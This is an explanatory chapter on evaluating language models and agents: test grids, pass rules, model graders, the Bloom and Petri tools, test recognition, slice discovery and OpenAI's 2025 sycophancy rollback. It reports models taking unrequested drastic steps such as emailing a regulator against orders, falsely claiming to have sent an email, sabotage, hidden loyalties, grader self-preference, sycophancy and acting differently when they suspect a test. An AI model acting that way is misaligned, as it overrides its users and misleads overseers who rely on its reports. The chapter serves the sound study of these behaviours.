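Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran tests like this in 2025. It gave models routine office tasks at fictional organisations and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to expose the wrongdoing on their own initiative. The researchers then changed one fact at a time. In one version, the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Models tried to expose it less often, but some still did. Removing the models' explicit freedom to act independently generally had a larger effect.

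*INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the documentation of an agent's tools to build a test grid. Each row is a parameter, a piece of information that a tool needs, such as the start time of a guest's access to a smart lock. Each column is a kind of request rather than a test type. The agent should carry out a valid request, refuse or warn about an impossible one, and ask a question when essential information is missing.

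Agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, made mistakes in all three columns. When a user wanted weekly access for a guest, which the lock did not support, the agent granted permanent access. When another user wanted access "tomorrow", the agent granted it for the whole day without asking which hours.

### One row for a customer-service assistant

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that can look up orders and open returns. The shop accepts returns of unopened goods within 30 days of delivery. For the row "applying the returns rule", the team writes four messages and tests each one in 20 separate conversations. The results are invented.

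| Test type | Customer's message | Expected behaviour | Correct runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFT | "My kettle came 12 days ago and it's still sealed. Can I send it back?" | Opens a return | 20 |
| INV | "got a kettle off you 12 days back, never opened it, don't want it" | Opens a return, as before | 19 |
| DIR | "My kettle came 45 days ago and it's still sealed. Can I send it back?" | Declines instead | 13 |
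| INV | The 45-day message, plus "I've been a customer for ten years" | Declines, as before | 6 |

The team counts a test as passed if at least 19 of 20 runs are correct, so the assistant passes both 12-day tests and fails both 45-day tests. An assistant that opened a return for everyone would also have passed the 12-day tests. The irrelevant remark in the last message makes the assistant break the returns rule twice as often.

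The team compares success rates for the invariance tests because single replies can differ by chance. If the assistant opened a return on 90% of runs with either wording, one run of each would give different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the wording made no difference.

The pass rule strongly affects which assistants pass. If all 20 runs had to succeed, an assistant that was right 95% of the time would have only a 36% chance of passing (0.95²⁰). If one success in 20 were enough, an assistant that was right 14% of the time would pass 95% of the time. That rule can suit programming tasks, where software can check every attempt and keep one that works. A customer sees only one reply, so the shop needs a rule based on the success rate.

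Twenty runs are also too few to enforce the rule reliably. An assistant that gets a message wrong 10% of the time would still get at least 19 of 20 runs right 39% of the time. If the team ran the message 100 times and allowed up to three failures, that assistant would pass less than 1% of the time. An assistant with a 1% failure rate would pass about 98% of the time under either rule.

These runs measure how the assistant handles one message, but real customers will write others. With 100 runs, the team would learn more about how the assistant handles customers' messages by running 50 messages twice each than by running five messages 20 times each, for the same reason that new forms of negation reveal more than new nouns.

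Repeating a test is most useful when its results are mixed. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) ran each of 50 scenarios five times and scored how strongly the target model showed an unwanted behaviour. Scores were stable for scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behaviour, but varied widely between runs for scenarios with middling averages.

### Deciding whether a reply passes

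The simplest way to grade the kettle tests is with code. The shop's software records every return, so a program can check whether the assistant opened one. Code can also check a word limit, the format of a reply, or whether a program written by the model runs correctly. These checks take few resources to run and give the same result every time.

But the log of actions doesn't show what the assistant told the customer. The assistant may say it has opened a return when it hasn't, so a tester has to compare its reply with the log. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault in Claude Opus 4.8, which said during simulated office work that it had sent an email, although it had no email tool.

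For the text itself, the team can write a rubric listing what a reply must and must not contain. For the 45-day message, the rubric might require the assistant to state the 30-day limit correctly, not promise an exception, and mention the manufacturer's guarantee. If each item has a yes-or-no answer, the team can see which part of a reply was wrong. With a single score from 1 to 10, the grader has to decide how much each part matters.

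Reading thousands of conversations takes people too long, so developers often use another language model to grade them against a rubric. Gupta and colleagues compared the scores of 11 model graders with people's scores for 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two graders put the transcripts in the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Opus agreed with people most on very low and very high scores. Most of the few large disagreements involved technical jargon or borderline behaviour.

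These results are good but somewhat inflated, because the researchers had refined the grading instructions by correcting the mistakes of these same models. Correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low overall. A grader that scored every transcript one point too high would still have a near-perfect correlation. But Bloom counts a behaviour as present from 7 out of 10, so this grader would wrongly flag every transcript that deserved a 6.

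Graders also differ in consistency. When Gupta and colleagues had models score the same 50 transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably. A grader can give the same wrong score every time, so this test can't replace a comparison with people's scores.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found that a grader's scores agreed better with people's when it scored one quality at a time than when it scored a long list of qualities at once. For this comparison, they used 65 transcripts that people had checked for signs that the target model suspected it was being tested. At least one version of the grader had already flagged each transcript, so the comparison can't measure how many cases every version missed. They did not check their other grades, including those for harmful behaviour, against human judgement.

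Graders may also favour their own work. Gupta and colleagues tested this by asking models to choose the best of several options, one of which was labelled as the model's own. More reasoning reduced the bias of Claude Sonnet 4, mainly because the model more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. A tester can reduce the risk by hiding who wrote each reply and using graders from several companies.

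When a behaviour is rare, a grader's false alarms can outnumber the real cases, just as wrong labels can outnumber real failures when the target model is good. If 10 of 1,000 conversations contain a serious violation, a grader that catches all ten but wrongly flags 3% of the rest will flag about 40 conversations, three quarters of them wrongly.

### From a description of a behaviour to a scored suite

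Once a model can write test cases and grade the replies, a researcher can start from little more than a description of the behaviour to test. This approach began with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write 154 sets of test questions. Crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the expected answers. One finding was that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. Most of the tests were single questions with fixed answer options, whereas newer tools can conduct whole conversations.

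Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, has four stages:

1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and works out what to measure.
2. A model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, each with a situation, a user and any tools.
3. A model plays the user and simulates the tools while the target model responds.
4. A grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the whole suite.

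Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three suites of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. One behaviour was delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's false beliefs, such as the belief that they can communicate telepathically with a pet. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. The tests took only a few days to develop.

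To check that Bloom measures what it should, its developers created ten altered models by secretly instructing each to behave in an odd way, such as flattering users or becoming ever more cheerful. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the originals. The exception was the model instructed to promote itself, and the transcripts showed that the original promoted itself about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects behaviours as strong as those an instruction produces, but a behaviour that appears in one conversation in a thousand is much harder to find.

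Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) offer a more demanding test of such tools in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that the models do not reveal when asked.

Bloom's results also depend on the models that run it. For the model meant to be more cheerful, the average score was about six points higher than the original's when most models played the user, but only one point higher with GPT-5. Changing how much reasoning the testing models did also changed the ranking of four Claude models for self-preference, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost always the least biased. An elicitation rate therefore depends on the test's settings as well as the target model, and a team should publish those settings with the rate.

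Petri, which Anthropic released two months before Bloom, is for exploring what a model might do. The researcher writes a short instruction, called a seed, for example to test whether the model will deceive its employer. A generator model, called the auditor, improvises a scenario and plays the user and the tools. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A grader then scores the transcript for many behaviours at once, so that people can read the worst cases first.

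The first version of Petri came with 111 seeds, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number to 181. Two auditors ran every seed on each target model, producing 362 transcripts per model. Graders from three companies scored every transcript, giving each model 1,086 scores per behaviour. These scores are not independent, since each seed produces six of them. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on how many of the seeds could bring out a given behaviour. The scores are more useful for comparing models on the same seeds.

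In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Anthropic hopes this will make the results credible to other developers. Petri's third version, released at the same time, connects to Bloom, so a researcher can use Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how often it occurs. Meridian Labs now works on Petri with a team from the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Inspect Petri*, the lab's documentation for the current software. The institute has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Researchers have also built Gram, a similar framework for testing Gemini agents.

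These tools generate the scenarios, but people still decide which behaviours to test. Anthropic has partly automated that decision too, with a method that searches for categories of user request that reliably make a model act out of character.

Petri and Bloom are poor at comparisons that need an exact change to the input. Each run generates a new conversation, so a tester can't be sure that only one word differs between two cases. INVs and DIRs should use fixed messages written by the tester, which Bloom supports for single-turn tests. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to judge whether a difficult proof or program is correct, because the grader may not be able to check it.

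### Altered exam questions and reworded requests

*Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (Ul Haq and Cabot, 2026) tested 60 models on 30 sample exams for software testers. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash passed every exam. The exams are available online, so the models might have memorised the answers. To check this, the researchers took 87 questions that each of the two models had answered correctly and altered them in six ways, which gave 515 new questions per model. GPT-5 got 93.6% of them right and Gemini 3 Flash 91.5%. The table shows the number of wrong answers for each type of change.

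| Change to the question | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 3 | 8 |
| One neutral sentence added | 4 | 7 |
| Several neutral sentences added | 5 | 8 |
| Answer options in a new order | 4 | 5 |
| Irrelevant options added | 5 | 7 |
| All options replaced by irrelevant ones, plus "none of the above" | 12 | 8 |

The last change makes "none of the above" the correct answer, so it is not an invariance test. Excluding that change, GPT-5 failed about 5% of the altered questions and Gemini about 8%. Models that had only memorised the wording or the letter of the right answer would have done much worse.

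Even these low rates may overstate the effect of the changes. The researchers chose questions that the models had answered correctly, and some of those answers may have been lucky. GPT-5 also has no setting that makes its answers repeatable. To measure how many errors the new wording caused, a tester would have to ask the model the original questions again and subtract the errors it made on those.

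For agents, rewording exposed many more faults. Feng and colleagues worked with 80 tool functions in areas such as finance and smart homes. A language model wrote one simple request for each cell of their grid, then reworded it while trying to keep the user's intention. One strategy was to split a sum of money into two amounts that the agent had to add up. A second check removed versions that had changed the intention, and a small model predicted which remaining versions were most likely to confuse the agent. The five ranked highest went to the agent.

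Agents running on GPT-4o-mini made at least one mistake in 55% to 74% of the cells, depending on the area and the kind of request. One mistake in five attempts was enough to count a cell, so these figures are not failure rates. The method also picked requests because they looked difficult, so ordinary users would probably see fewer mistakes. Newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old too, made mistakes in fewer cells.

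An existing safety benchmark had 60 test cases for a function that sends emails, but they covered only 11% of the grid's cells for valid requests and 7% of those for impossible ones. Feng and colleagues defined the cells themselves, so other testers might get different percentages. Still, a benchmark with almost no impossible requests can't show whether an agent refuses them.

### Models that recognise a test

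A current chat model may detect that a conversation looks staged and respond more carefully than it would to a real user. Passing a test is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use than it would be for a small classifier, which labels a test sentence in the same way as any other input.

Some models mention the suspicion in their reasoning. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study in which certain models did so in 17% to 21% of Petri conversations. Such remarks give a minimum, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. To get closer to a maximum, the researchers showed the target model a Petri transcript next to a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose Petri's half the time. This happened far less often with four models from 2026:

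| Target model | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The researchers used critique refinement to make the conversations more realistic. The auditor drafts several versions of its next message. A copy of the target model criticises them, the auditor revises them, and the copy chooses the version that looks most like real use. The method helped with every model, but even the best result was well short of 50%.

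Anthropic's earlier remedy was to filter out implausible messages from the auditor and use more detailed seeds. On Claude models, the two measures together reduced spoken suspicion by a median of 47%. Some clues have to stay because the test needs them. For example, testing whether a model would misuse confidential files requires giving it access to some.

An add-on called Dish replaces the simulated software around the model with real software. Meridian Labs explains that a coding agent in a Dish test gets the same instructions and tools as in ordinary use, while the auditor plays the user. In coding tests, Dish raised the share of Petri transcripts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged more realistic from 9% to 21%. For the other four models, the share stayed at 3% or less, and the models mentioned their suspicions about as often as before.

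Three of the four models in the table behaved worse in the more realistic tests. In one ordinary Petri conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the shopping assistant of a website that openly sold illegal drugs, and it refused nine times to help a buyer. In the realistic version, the instructions resembled those of a normal online shop and the buyer asked for sellers with good reviews. The model produced a ranked list, then refused at the next message.

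GPT-5.5, by contrast, behaved better in the realistic tests. Many of its worst actions in the ordinary ones were drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator after being bluntly ordered to ignore wrongdoing. The realistic conversations rarely put it under that kind of pressure. Similarly, Gram found that sabotage by Gemini agents fell to almost zero when the tests were more realistic and encouraged misbehaviour less. An artificial test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better.

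These comparisons can't isolate the effect of recognising a test, because the realistic versions also made the requests subtler and longer, and sometimes drifted away from the behaviour that the seed was supposed to test. Anthropic saw a related problem with its own changes. Some models appeared to behave better only because they overlooked an opportunity for misconduct that was now less obvious.

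Testers can avoid staging many scenarios by starting from real conversations. OpenAI has had new models write replies to real conversations, with identifying details removed, and the models classed these conversations as tests about as rarely as they did in ordinary use. This works well for common situations, but the records may not include rare and dangerous ones, so testers still have to invent those.

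A tester can also recalculate the result without the conversations in which the target model mentions a test. When Gupta and colleagues removed such conversations, along with unrealistic and invalid ones, the measured rate of self-preference in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose slightly. This correction is easy, but it misses every case in which the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

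## Does a broad grid find the mistakes?

A team that fills in a grid hopes that broad coverage will bring its model's mistakes to light. This depends on three assumptions:

- The categories that people choose match the places where the model fails.
- A few test cases can stand for a whole category.
- A failure on a simple test matters when people use the model.

Software testers faced a similar question decades ago. In partition testing, a tester divides a program's inputs into categories and tries some from each. If all the inputs in a category succeeded or failed together, one test per category would be enough, but real categories are rarely so uniform. In *Partition testing does not inspire confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) used theoretical models to study when this method finds failures. They concluded that it works better when testers draw the categories narrowly around failures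 they expect, and that passing such tests usually gives little reason to trust the program.

An invented example shows why narrow categories help. Suppose a model fails on 0.2% of all inputs, and every failure involves negation, which occurs in 10% of inputs. The failure rate within negation is then 2%. A team that runs ten random tests in each of ten equally common rows has an 18% chance of finding a failure (1 − 0.98¹⁰). It would have the same chance without a grid if it drew 100 inputs at random (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). Now suppose the team correctly guesses that the failures all involve negation at the end of a sentence, which occurs in 1% of inputs. The failure rate in this narrower row is 20%, so the good guess raises the chance that ten tests find a failure from 18% to 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

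### Whether human categories match the failures

Researchers can check the categories that people choose against categories drawn from data. In slice discovery, a program looks for groups of inputs on which a model does badly, and a person or a language model then describes what the inputs in each group have in common.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of capabilities from an existing benchmark. A language model describes the ability that each question requires, and a program turns the descriptions into vectors and groups similar ones. It then divides the groups repeatedly until each contains one question, so the capabilities run from broad to narrow. The tree can show differences that a single row for mathematics would average out. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements, but only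 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

EvalTree reports a group as a weakness only if the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold both in the group and in each of its larger subgroups. Otherwise it searches further down the tree. For example, reporting algebra as a weakness would mislead the developer if the model did badly overall because it can't do abstract algebra but handled basic operations well.

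To check the results, Zeng and colleagues placed new questions in the tree according to their vectors. Accuracy on the questions placed in weak branches was generally below the threshold, as expected. But the method can only find weaknesses that the benchmark's questions test, and a low score does not always mean the model is at fault. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of requests about sensitive communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied.

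Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, look for slices of ordinary text on which one language model predicts the words better than another. The method has five steps:

1. For each word in a large collection of text (about 80 million words in the experiments), a small language model produces 768 numbers that represent the word in its context.
2. The program adds the probabilities that the two models under comparison gave to the word. It gives these two numbers extra weight so that the other 768 don't drown them out.
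3. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each of these vectors from a few of 3,000 possible features.
4. For each feature, the program collects up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. It keeps the feature only if the two models' probabilities for those words clearly differ.
5. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes what the words have in common and then checks its description against the examples. The researchers corrected or discarded the descriptions that were still wrong.

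In the third step, the autoencoder turns a vector *x* into features *f*(*x*) and back into an approximation *x̂*:

*f*(*x*) = TopK(ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc))

*x̂* = *f*(*x*) *W*_dec + *b*_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps only the largest values, on average 50 per word. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to make *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to capture a pattern that recurs across many words.

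The resulting slices were far narrower than the rows of a typical grid. One contained the word "were" in phrases like "if you were", and another contained exclamation marks after emotional statements. Larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost equal average scores, but comparing them produced more slices than any other comparison in the study. Tjuatja and Neubig also used the slices to predict which of two models would use a certain word or symbol more often in its own writing, and six of their eight predictions held up in samples of 500 texts from each model.

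Some of these differences, such as how well a model predicts tabs in a story, would matter to few users. BehaviorBox also discards slices on which both models do equally badly, so it can miss weaknesses they share. SynthEval has the same problem when it ranks sentences by disagreement. Tjuatja and Neubig present BehaviorBox as a way to find hypotheses that a tester can then investigate with a tool like CheckList.

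Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed the need for that further step in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, a study of how people interpret discovered slices. The slices contained photographs in which a model had to find objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices and described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

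Descriptions based on slices from a program called Domino were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for another program, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of the model's mistakes. Only Domino was clearly better than the random collections. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from the two programs.

How coherent a slice looked was almost no help in predicting whether its description was right. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a slice were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of the two programs' slices. This is probably because the programs search for mistakes. A program might group a dozen snowy photographs in which the model missed a stop sign and leave out a hundred snowy ones in which it found the sign. The slice would look convincing even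 if snow had no effect on the model's accuracy.

The study was small and used images, but the same problem can arise with text. A tester who finds a slice should write or collect new cases that fit its description, without first checking whether the model fails on them, and then measure the failure rate on those cases. People can also help earlier by confirming which mistakes belong together. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a toxicity classifier. By choosing which examples to ask about, the program identified several slices with competitive accuracy using 2% to 10% of the available labels.

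Evidence from larger models suggests that familiar categories leave out common mistakes. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify the first major error in each of about 7,000 wrong answers, given by 83 models on 35 datasets, and to group the errors into 17 categories. Logical errors were the most common, followed by omissions of something the task required, such as part of the question or a constraint. The researchers found hardly any discussion of these omissions in earlier work, except in research on information retrieval.

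CheckList's ten suggested capabilities do not include omission, understandably, since a classifier that returns one label can't leave anything out. The capabilities describe what is in the input, whereas an omission is a fault in the answer and can occur with almost any input. Categories drawn from errors have a weakness too. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that researchers choose the labels, and that nobody has independently measured how well they match the underlying causes.

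*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the failures that fixed benchmarks expose with those that an adaptive search can find. The search program alternates between looking for new topics and varying questions that the target model has already failed. It checks the expected answers with tools such as web search and Python. A second program then groups the failures by subject and by how the model went wrong.

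For four models from 2024 and 2025, the benchmark failures formed two to six groups, and the failures from the search formed 10 to 19. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of both and grouped them again, few groups contained failures from both sources. For Llama 3.1 8B, each source supplied about 240 failures, which formed four groups for the benchmark and 19 for the search, so the difference wasn't just due to the search finding more failures. Part of the difference may come from the method, since variations on one question naturally form a small, tight group. The grouping program also left 32% to 51% of the search's failures out of any group as noise, so many mistakes may fit no category.

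In newer GPT and Mistral models, failures became concentrated in specialised subjects, such as the hyperfine splitting of energy levels in atoms. If that trend continues, a grid's broad rows will match the failures of strong models less and less closely.

### Whether a few cases can stand for a category

Ribeiro and Lundberg report that AdaTest's users soon found failures in Microsoft's sentiment service on topics where CheckList had measured failure rates of only 4% and 0%. The service misread "I really like this place". It also labelled "Everything was freaking sensational" as negative and "I didn't think the food was that good" as positive.

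Microsoft may have changed the service between the two studies, so some of these failures may have been new. But the service's results in CheckList already varied widely within a single category. It passed every case of simple negated praise and failed 98.4% of cases where neutral words separated the negation from the praise.

If a model fails on a share *p* of the cases in a category, the chance that *n* randomly drawn cases include no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for *p* = 2%. The third row assumes that the model always fails on 2% of the forms of negation and never on the others.

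| How the tester chooses the cases | Chance of missing every failure |
|---|---|
| 50 random cases | 36% |
| 200 random cases | 2% |
| 200 cases built from four random forms of negation | 92% |
| Any number of cases from templates that can't produce the failing phrasing | 100% |

The reassuring results in the first two rows apply only if the tester can draw sentences at random from the whole category. A sample of real messages is usually the closest a team can come to that. Cases from templates are more like the last two rows. If the list of verbs contains "liked", "loved" and "enjoyed" but no present-tense verbs, the template will never produce "I really like this place", however many nouns the tester adds.

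A tester who thinks of negation as only "not" and "never" will miss many of its forms. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) lists others, including prefixes and suffixes ("careless"), verbs such as "forbid" and "deny", and phrases such as "no longer". It also cites studies from 2025 in which negation still made language tasks harder for large language models, so the negation row is still relevant.

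Even a good random sample will usually miss very rare failures. If a chat model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000, a test with 1,000 random requests will miss it 99% of the time. A service that handles ten million requests a day would produce about 100 such answers daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from a smaller test. They measure how likely each request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probability among many more requests. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Such a forecast still depends on testing the right kinds of request.

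### Whether failures on simple tests matter in use

Ribeiro and colleagues reported that BERT was 91.5% accurate on film-review sentences containing negation but failed on 84.8% of sentences like the one about the plane. These results are compatible because the film-review sentences were real ones that happened to contain a negation, whatever else they contained, while the correct verdict on the other sentences depended on the negation.

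*An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) examined eight popular datasets covering six tasks. The datasets contained fewer negations than general English, and a model could often ignore the negations and still give the right answer. Models trained on these datasets did substantially worse on examples with negation, especially where the negation was important.

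The two figures for BERT also give a rough upper limit on how common the difficult sentences were. BERT was wrong on 8.5% of the film-review sentences with negation. If it failed on 84.8% of real sentences like the one about the plane, these could make up at most about a tenth of the sentences with negation (8.5/84.8). Since 18% of all the sentences contained negation, that is at most about 1.8% of the dataset. The fault would have been minor for someone who only wanted to sort similar film reviews.

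It could matter more in other kinds of text. Airline passengers may write about low expectations more often than film critics do, and a model that relies on other words in the sentence will fail whenever those words suggest the wrong answer. The simple test is a better guide than the accuracy figure to what may happen when the text changes, though the accuracy figure is better for predicting performance on more text of the same kind.

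To decide what to repair, a team needs to know how often a situation occurs and how much harm a mistake does, as well as the failure rate. In this invented example, an airline uses a sentiment model to sort 100,000 messages a month:

| Situation | Messages | Failure rate | Mistakes | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise with the negation at the end | 200 | 85% | 170 | Staff read a compliment as a complaint |
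| Typing errors | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | A message reaches the wrong team and arrives an hour late |
| A passenger reports an injury in neutral language | 10 | 30% | 3 | Nobody contacts the passenger |

The airline should probably start with the injury reports, even though negation has the highest failure rate and typing errors cause the most mistakes. It can't set these priorities from CheckList's failure rates alone, because they don't include how often users would meet each bug or how much harm it would do. The severity ratings in CheckList's user study covered harm, with 4 out of 5 meaning that the model might be unfit for release, but not frequency.

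A team can estimate how often a situation occurs by labelling a random sample of real messages, but a sample of 1,000 would probably contain no injury reports. For rare and serious situations, the team has to decide how much failure it can accept before it knows how often those situations occur.

### A missing row: the sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

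OpenAI had tested the update with its standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Experts talked to the model, and a small share of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one in ordinary use. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model.

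None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over these impressions and released the update. It completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

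OpenAI already had the idea for a sycophancy row. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and Ethan Perez and colleagues had tested models for it in 2022. A team that turned each rule in the Model Spec into a row, as Microsoft's developers did with their definitions of offensive content, would have included sycophancy.

The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so if users rate flattery highly, a model that learns to flatter them in training will also do well on the test.

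Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It planned an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback. The new tests cover the row that was missing in April 2025, and giving more weight to testers' impressions may help catch problems in rows that nobody has thought of yet.

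### What the grid does well

The grid's creators claimed that it makes people test what they would otherwise skip, and their experiment with the Quora model supports this well. They did not claim that the grid would find every mistake, or that a model that passed was sound.

A grid can also cover situations that are missing from the data. Slice discovery can only group failures that already appear in the data, so it can't find failures that would affect customers a team doesn't have yet, whereas a person can add a row to the grid for those customers in an afternoon.

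The AdaTest results partly support using a grid. Participants found the failures in Microsoft's service because someone had given them topics such as negated praise to explore. Ribeiro and Lundberg recommend CheckList as a guide for organising AdaTest's topics and listing the capabilities to test. The grid was useful for choosing where to search, and its low failure rates were misleading only if taken as a reason to stop testing.

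Hamlet and Taylor made a similar distinction between categories that aim at coverage, to build confidence in a program, and categories that concentrate on parts likely to be faulty. A row called "negation" aims at coverage. Their analysis suggests that a tester's time is better spent on a row that targets a likely fault, such as "negation that comes after the opinion it reverses".

### Signs that coverage is too thin

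A row with hundreds of cases may contain only two or three sentence patterns. Counting the patterns takes a minute and shows how much of the category the tests cover. If the row has no failures, the tester can take ten passing cases and reword them freely, for example by changing the tense, adding a second sentence or using slang. A failure among the reworded cases means the templates were too narrow.

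Large differences in results within a row suggest that the row is too broad. If the model passes every case with "didn't" and fails every case with "can't say I", the team should split the row and look for more forms like the second.

Another check is to take 100 random mistakes from real use and try to assign each to a row. A mistake that fits nowhere suggests a missing row, while one that fits a row with a low failure rate suggests that the row is missing a pattern. The team building a model to detect tasks in emails thought it had fixed false alarms about waiting until AdaTest turned up sentences like "John will wait for the decision".

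Two people can also test the same row independently and compare the faults they find to estimate how many they missed. Suppose one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 3 are the same. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations, and their formula gives a total of about 12 × 10 / 3 = 40 faults. The two testers have found 19 between them, so about 21 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both people tend to find the easy faults, which makes the overlap larger than chance would.

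Finally, if experienced testers dislike a model that passes every test, the team should find out why. The testers may be reacting to a behaviour that the grid has no row for, and a few of the conversations that bothered them can become the first test cases for that behaviour.

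## Training a model on the tests it failed

Failed tests come with the right answers, so a developer can use them as training examples. The developer should first find out why the model fails. More examples may solve the problem if the training data contained too few sentences like "I can't say I love the food", but they will help little if this kind of model can't readily learn the ability.

### Finding the cause with a small dose

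*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed a quick experiment to distinguish the two causes. The developer fine-tunes the model on a small part of a challenge set, then measures its accuracy on the rest and on the original test data. The table shows how to interpret the result.

| After the extra training | Likely cause of the failures |
|---|---|
| Challenge accuracy rises to about the original level, and original accuracy holds | The training data lacked such examples |
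| Neither accuracy changes much | The model can't readily learn the ability |
| Original accuracy falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one contains a shortcut |

Liu and colleagues gave extra training on failed tests to models older than BERT that judged whether one sentence followed from another. For one model, training on 100 examples from a negation set closed over 90% of the gap between its accuracy on that set and its accuracy on the original test set. Extra training on spelling errors made little difference, even for a version of the model that read words letter by letter.

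Training on 100 examples from a numerical test set closed the whole gap between accuracy on that set and on the original test set, but accuracy on the original set fell substantially. The model probably didn't learn arithmetic from so few examples, and the researchers found that three simple rules could label more than 80% of the numerical set correctly. For instance, 35% of the examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of these were labelled "neutral".

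A model can also improve on the tests by learning a shortcut. The negation set consisted of ordinary examples with "and false is not true" added to the second sentence, so a model could close the gap by ignoring those five words without understanding negation any better. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the same concern for question answering, where inoculated models may have overfitted to quirks of the challenge set. If a model doesn't improve, it may have been trained on too few challenge examples, so Liu and colleagues tried several amounts.

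The third outcome also occurred with a larger model. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) took a RoBERTa model that checked statements against tables and fine-tuned it on 100 to 300 altered examples. The model improved on altered examples but got worse on the original tests.

A model's written reasoning can contain clues to why it fails. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) studied small models after reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct answer, and collected phrases that appeared mostly in failed attempts. Some phrases pointed to a missing skill, such as "the inverse of A" in matrix problems. Others pointed to unproductive behaviour, such as "Let's recheck", after which a model with a billion weights rarely recovered.

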